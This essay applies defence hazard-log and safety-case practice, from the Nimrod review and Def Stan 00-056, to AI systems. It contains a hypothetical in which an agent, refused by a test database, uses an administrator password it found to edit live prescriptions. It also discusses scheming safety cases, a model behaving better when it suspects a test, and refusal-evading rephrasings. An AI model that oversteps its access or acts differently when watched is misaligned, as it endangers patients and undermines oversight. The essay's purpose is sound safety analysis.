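Even so, in his 2017 speech Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable tools in modern risk management", though open to abuse, and said they were here to stay. His Review had recommended keeping them, but as a single, concise "risk case" for each type of aircraft, backed by a single risk register and maintained throughout the aircraft's life. The new name was meant to remind people that they were managing risk, not assuming safety. He wanted the regulator to own the risk case, the services to write it in-house, and front-line crews and maintainers to have a major part in it.

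In December 2009 the defence secretary, Bob Ainsworth, told the Commons how the government would implement the Review (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). The ministry rejected the name "risk case", saying it would cause confusion, but agreed in principle with most of the substance. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* compares each proposal with the ministry's response and the position in 2012.

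The largest change was that the ministry gave ownership of each in-service safety case to a duty holder, a senior officer accountable for the risk to life from the flying under their command. The new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, began work in April 2010, setting the rules and auditing compliance. This separation seems sensible, because a regulator that owned the safety cases would have been auditing its own work. Industry continued to supply the initial design safety case.

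Haddon-Cave had also wanted one register of risks to life covering all military aircraft. The ministry instead made duty holders responsible for each platform's register, with a common risk matrix across military aviation. By 2012 the registers existed, but the audit panel found that the work of making them consistent with one another was unfinished. The panel had not examined in detail whether safety cases had become shorter.

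Haddon-Cave proposed redefining the safety case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP". The ministry accepted this for aviation, and in 2012 the Military Aviation Authority expected the next issue of Def Stan 00-056 to include it. The change seems to have disappeared, since Issue 8 and the regulator's own manual still use "structured argument". The older wording may be better for avoiding Kelly's trap, because a log full of closed entries could be mistaken for reasonable confirmation but is clearly not an argument.

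The idea of a single register has lasted longer. The Military Aviation Authority now expects each aircraft to have a "Unified Risk Register", which combines equipment risks with those from areas such as training and assesses them against how people fly the aircraft. Every mitigation needs evidence and an owner. The regulator introduced its manual partly because it had found, years after the loss of the Nimrod, that safety cases too often collected evidence without connecting it to the claim of safety. The manual suggests asking duty holders which of their controls are weak, why they can tolerate the weakness, and whether in-service reports support or contradict their beliefs about those controls.

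## What AI safety writers propose to borrow, and how far it carries over

Safety engineers were considering how to log the hazards of machine learning (software that learns its behaviour from data) before chatbots became popular. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, such as driverless vehicles, for Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. One template covers hazard analysis, whose results usually go into a hazard log. It includes a table of likely weaknesses in the analysis, such as being unable to show that the list of hazards is complete or to say how often a learned component will fail. Both problems are harder for a general-purpose AI model, which has no fixed job.

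### Three recent proposals

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) suggest hazard logs for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They discuss the log in two short paragraphs, describing it as a way to track which hazards need mitigating. They suggest that developers are well placed to keep one because they already publish evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do) and system cards (documents on a model's risks and safeguards). These do seem to provide the raw material, but somebody would still have to identify the hazards in them and give each one a status and an owner.

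The same paper treats "CBRN capabilities", a model's ability to help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as a hazardous event. This is too broad for a log entry, for the same reason that "fuel tank" is. The entry "A user obtains instructions for making a nerve agent by rephrasing a refused request" would be more useful, because a control can prevent that event.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. DeepMind described three threats, in which the model might sabotage code, research or decisions. The reviewers thought this a useful start, but they found no structured record of the threats, such as a hazard log with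 causes, consequences and severity ratings. They saw only published material, so DeepMind may have such a log internally.

They also found no targets for reducing risk and nothing linking each evaluation to a safety requirement. Without these, a reader can see that the model failed a test of stealth but not how badly it had to fail for the company to call it safe. Barrett and colleagues want developers to feed operational data, such as near misses and odd behaviour, back into the hazard log, which is a good idea but gets only one bullet point in an appendix.

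*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), from the software company Red Hat, is the most detailed proposal. It puts a hazard log inside a published system card that other software can read. Each hazard gets an identifier, such as ASH-2025-0142, modelled on the numbers that security researchers give to software flaws. A company could program its release process to block any new version whose card lists a hazard without a mitigation status.

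Their worked example is a health chatbot whose users discover that they can get dangerous medical advice by framing their questions around celebrity wellness trends. The safety team gives the hazard a number. Engineers make a filter more sensitive and change the chatbot's standing instructions. The company then publishes a new version of the card with the hazard in its log.

In this example, the hazard appears in the public log only after the fix. A defence log would have had an open entry while the chatbot was still giving the advice. The delay is defensible because publishing an unfixed trick helps people who want to use it, and a company could keep the open entries in an internal version. The release check is a bigger worry because it looks for a mitigation status, which an employee in a hurry could supply by typing "mitigated".

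Sidhpurwala and colleagues also define a safety hazard as unexpected behaviour outside the system's intended design. The Nimrod's fuel valve and hot-air duct both worked as designed, so this definition would have excluded the danger they posed. Def Stan 00-056 requires contractors to consider the undesired effects of normal functions too, and an AI hazard log should probably cover them as well.

| Feature of the log | Feakins and colleagues | Barrett and colleagues | Sidhpurwala and colleagues |
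|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of an entry | Hazards that need mitigating | Causes, consequences, severity | Identifier, probability, safeguards |
| Owner for each control | None, though a "risk owner" accepts the risk that remains | None | None |
| Transfer between organisations | None | None | None |
| Rule for closing an entry | None | None | None, only a release check |
| Updating | Not specified for the log | Operational data | New version of the card |

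The gaps matter because the Nimrod's log listed the hot-air duct, but one organisation handed over unfinished entries and another changed their status without good evidence. An AI company that adopted the list of hazards without the rules on who owns entries and how they are transferred and closed could repeat these failures.

### What British defence already requires of machine learning

A safety engineer can usually trace a requirement to the part of a program that carries it out, but a learned model has no line of code for a requirement such as "do not use passwords that nobody gave you". Def Stan 00-056 lets contractors offer other arguments when they cannot trace a requirement into learned software, but the Ministry of Defence still expects them to preserve the requirement's intent and to set out how they will do so in the safety management plan.

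The standard also notes that autonomous systems can behave unexpectedly because of how they work. When someone observes such behaviour, the contractor should find out whether it is part of the design or "counter-evidence", a sign that the system may not meet its safety requirements. This advice would suit AI agents, models that carry out tasks by using software tools, because they often find solutions that nobody planned. Such a solution might be harmless, but someone has to check whether it needs an entry in the log.

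The UK Ministry of Defence's policy for its own AI projects, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024), requires each project to analyse the hazards that AI introduces, including those from faulty data, and to pass any new ones to the people responsible for the safety of the whole system. If a requirement depends on learned behaviour, the project must show that the training method and the data together meet the requirement's intent.

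JSP 936 is stricter than SMP11 about handovers. When AI moves from development into use, the senior officer responsible for AI in the receiving organisation must understand and accept the risk. The instruction to projects in SMP11 is only to pass on the information. But the cover note to JSP 936 describes the policy as in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. The policy therefore shows the ministry's aims more reliably than its projects' current practice.

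The Military Aviation Authority is more cautious. Its guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), covers AI that can affect an aircraft's flight path, engines or safety features. The Authority wants the safety case to include all the associated risks and the uncertainty in any attempt to quantify them. It recommends that early projects use models that stay fixed after training, and suggests adding a conventionally built safety monitor to keep the whole system within bounds.

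A monitor of this kind is easier to build for an aircraft than for an office agent, because a minimum altitude is much easier to specify than which emails an agent should never send.

### What AI developers already document

Some AI developers publish risk reports, which assess the danger from their models at a particular time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's. Like a hazard log report, a risk report gives reviewers a snapshot. But a defence contractor must keep a live log from which its report is drawn, and an outsider reading a risk report usually can't tell whether the AI developer has such a log.

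The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in 2025, comes closer to a hazard log on ownership. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to document their assessments and safeguards for the most severe risks, and to define who in the company oversees, owns and monitors those risks and who provides assurance. This allocates responsibility within one company, whereas a hazard log names an owner for each control, who may work for a different organisation.

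### An entry for an AI agent

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to maintain its electronic prescribing software. The agent runs on an AI developer's model, and a software supplier has connected it to the hospital's systems. The supplier asks the agent to repair a fault in a test copy of the software. The test database refuses the connection, but the agent finds an administrator's password in an old settings file and uses it to connect to the live database instead.

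The hazard is that the agent has access to live prescriptions through a password nobody gave it for the task. The hazard has at least three causes: the password was in the file, the test machine could reach the live database, and the model treated finding a password as permission to use it. In the accident, the agent overwrites a prescription while testing its repair, and a patient receives ten times the intended dose.

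| Control | Owner | Evidence for closing | Reopen when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove stored passwords and issue ones that expire with the task | Hospital | A scan of every file the agent can read finds no live password | A later scan finds one |
| Block test machines from the live database | Software supplier | Attempts to connect fail from every test machine | Somebody changes the network or gives the agent a new tool |
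| Train the model not to use passwords outside its task | AI developer | Test results for this version of the model, plus records from real use | The developer changes the model, or any customer reports a case |
| Have a pharmacist confirm every changed dose | Hospital pharmacy | Training records and a sample of confirmed changes | An audit finds an unconfirmed change |

The hospital might also want an alarm that sounds whenever the agent logs in to the live database. This would be worth having, but it may sound only after the agent has changed the dose. The Ministry of Defence ranks monitoring as its least preferred type of control, below engineering measures and even protective clothing.

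The training control would be the hardest to assign. Under a rule like the railway's, the developer would first have to make its own evaluation of the risk, and a developer with thousands of customers is unlikely to do this for one hospital. If the developer refuses, the hospital should leave that control open and make sure the other three are enough on their own.

### What a test result can support

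The hospital would want test results from the developer before anyone closes the training control. Suppose the developer runs the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off environment for running software safely) and counts how often the model uses passwords from outside the sandbox. An older model does so in 40% of scenarios and the new one in 3%. These numbers, like the others in this example, are illustrative.

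Putting 3% in the log as the frequency of the hazard would overstate it, because the agent can use a live password only when it can find one that works, and most misuses would not injure anybody. If the hospital's agent does 10,000 tasks a year, 3% would mean 300 misuses. Suppose instead that a usable password is within reach in 50 of those tasks, one misuse in ten changes a dose dangerously, and the pharmacist misses one dangerous change in twenty.

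| Illustrative figure | At a 3% rate of misuse | At a 40% rate of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a year with a live password in reach | 50 | 50 |
| Misuses a year | 1.5 | 20 |
| Dangerous changes a year | 0.15 | 2 |
| Dangerous doses reaching patients a year | 0.0075 | 0.1 |
| Average time between them | 133 years | 10 years |

If the password were within reach in 500 tasks instead of 50, the 133 years would fall to 13. The number of such tasks depends on how tidy the hospital's files are, so the developer's test cannot measure it. The 3% may not apply to the hospital either, because it is a share of test scenarios, and the hospital's tasks may give the agent more or less reason to look for a password. When projects demonstrate performance somewhere other than the final operational system, JSP 936 requires them to analyse, understand and mitigate the differences.

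Another problem with using the test as evidence for closure is that the model might suspect it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary work. A train driver who always checks the platform side when an inspector is in the cab may not do so on other days.

The effect could be large. Suppose the model suspects a test in a fraction *s* of scenarios and never misuses a password in those. Its misuse rate in the rest would then be 3% ÷ (1 − *s*). That is 6% if it suspects a test half the time, and 30% if it suspects one nine times in ten, which is not far below the older model's 40%. These are pessimistic assumptions, and the model may have improved. But the hospital can't tell from the 3% alone which explanation is right, so it should also want records of the agent's ordinary work before anyone closes the training control.

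### Hazards nobody has listed

An AI hazard log is open to the objection that nobody can list every way a general-purpose model might cause harm. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) accepts that completeness is hard to verify, but argues that developers make it harder by having no systematic method. The safety frameworks he examined mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting. Mylius thinks a safety case built on such methods cannot give high assurance that it has missed nothing significant.

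He recommends systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which engineers already use in aviation and rail. Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent and which hazards could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For every control action, they ask whether it could be dangerous to omit it, perform it wrongly, perform it at the wrong time, or continue it for too long or too short a time. Finally, they look for what might cause each of these errors.

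In the hospital example, one control action is suspending the agent's access after a misuse. The supplier might fail to suspend it, suspend the wrong account, act after the dose has changed, or restore access before anyone has removed the password. A workshop could easily miss the last of these. The method need not take much staff time, since two Google engineers working part-time for five months used it to find defects behind at least four major incidents. However, their pilot dealt with keeping services running, not with AI.

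STPA can analyse only the system that people have drawn. If nobody knows that the agent can read old settings files, the diagram won't include them. The better reply to the objection may be that some controls work against hazards nobody has listed. Proper work on the Nimrod's duct might have protected against such hazards. Removing live passwords protects patients whether the agent would misuse one by mistake, through scheming, or because an outsider has tricked it.

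### Likelihoods nobody knows

When contractors cannot practically quantify a risk's severity or likelihood, the Ministry of Defence tells them to use justified qualitative estimates of a reasonable worst case, with its agreement. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly suggest assuming the worst case if necessary, and gaining experience through a limited first deployment. Mylius adds that expert judgement may be the best available method when data is sparse and the possible harm is severe.

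This works reasonably well for the hospital, which could assume the agent will use any password it finds and design the other controls accordingly. It works less well for the extreme risks that worry many AI safety researchers. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear infinite. They suggest the ALARP principle eases the problem, because a company may stop adding safety measures when further ones would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

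That seems unlikely to help. If the harm is infinite, so is the benefit of preventing any part of it, so no finite cost is disproportionate. A company would instead have to set a maximum tolerable probability, which it can't get from a hazard log or from ALARP.

### Models that change within months

An AI developer may replace a model within months, while railway door controls may stay in use for decades. Barrett and colleagues propose that developers reassess a safety case after a model update, a jump in capability, a change in how people use the system, or new information about threats. Google DeepMind said its safety case for one model would cover that model's immediate successors for four months, but did not tie that limit to anything measurable.

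The same triggers could reopen log entries. A company that generates its system card automatically, as Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose, could set its release software to reopen every control that depends on the model whenever the version number changes. JSP 936 requires teams to test both the old and new behaviour of an updated model, because a model can lose abilities.

The drawback is that the training control will never close if the hospital needs three months of records to close it and the developer changes the model every two months. It may be correct to leave that control open. The blocked network and the missing passwords do not depend on which model the agent runs on, so evidence for them lasts longer, and the hospital has good reason to spend its money on those controls first.

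### A company that judges its own work

An AI developer may write the log, own most of the controls and decide when to close the entries. Defence divides these jobs. A contractor's own safety auditor must be independent of the areas they audit. If the Ministry of Defence also appoints an independent safety auditor, the contractor must give that auditor reasonable access to the safety information. The ministry can insist on this because it is the customer, whereas a hospital buying access to a model on standard terms has much less power to make such demands.

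QinetiQ's sign-off on the Nimrod showed that independence is not enough by itself, and access matters too. Barrett and colleagues were independent of Google DeepMind and read its safety case closely, but they had only the published material and could not find out whether the company kept a hazard log. An auditor with the access that Def Stan 00-056 requires could have asked the company whether it kept one and, if so, to see it.
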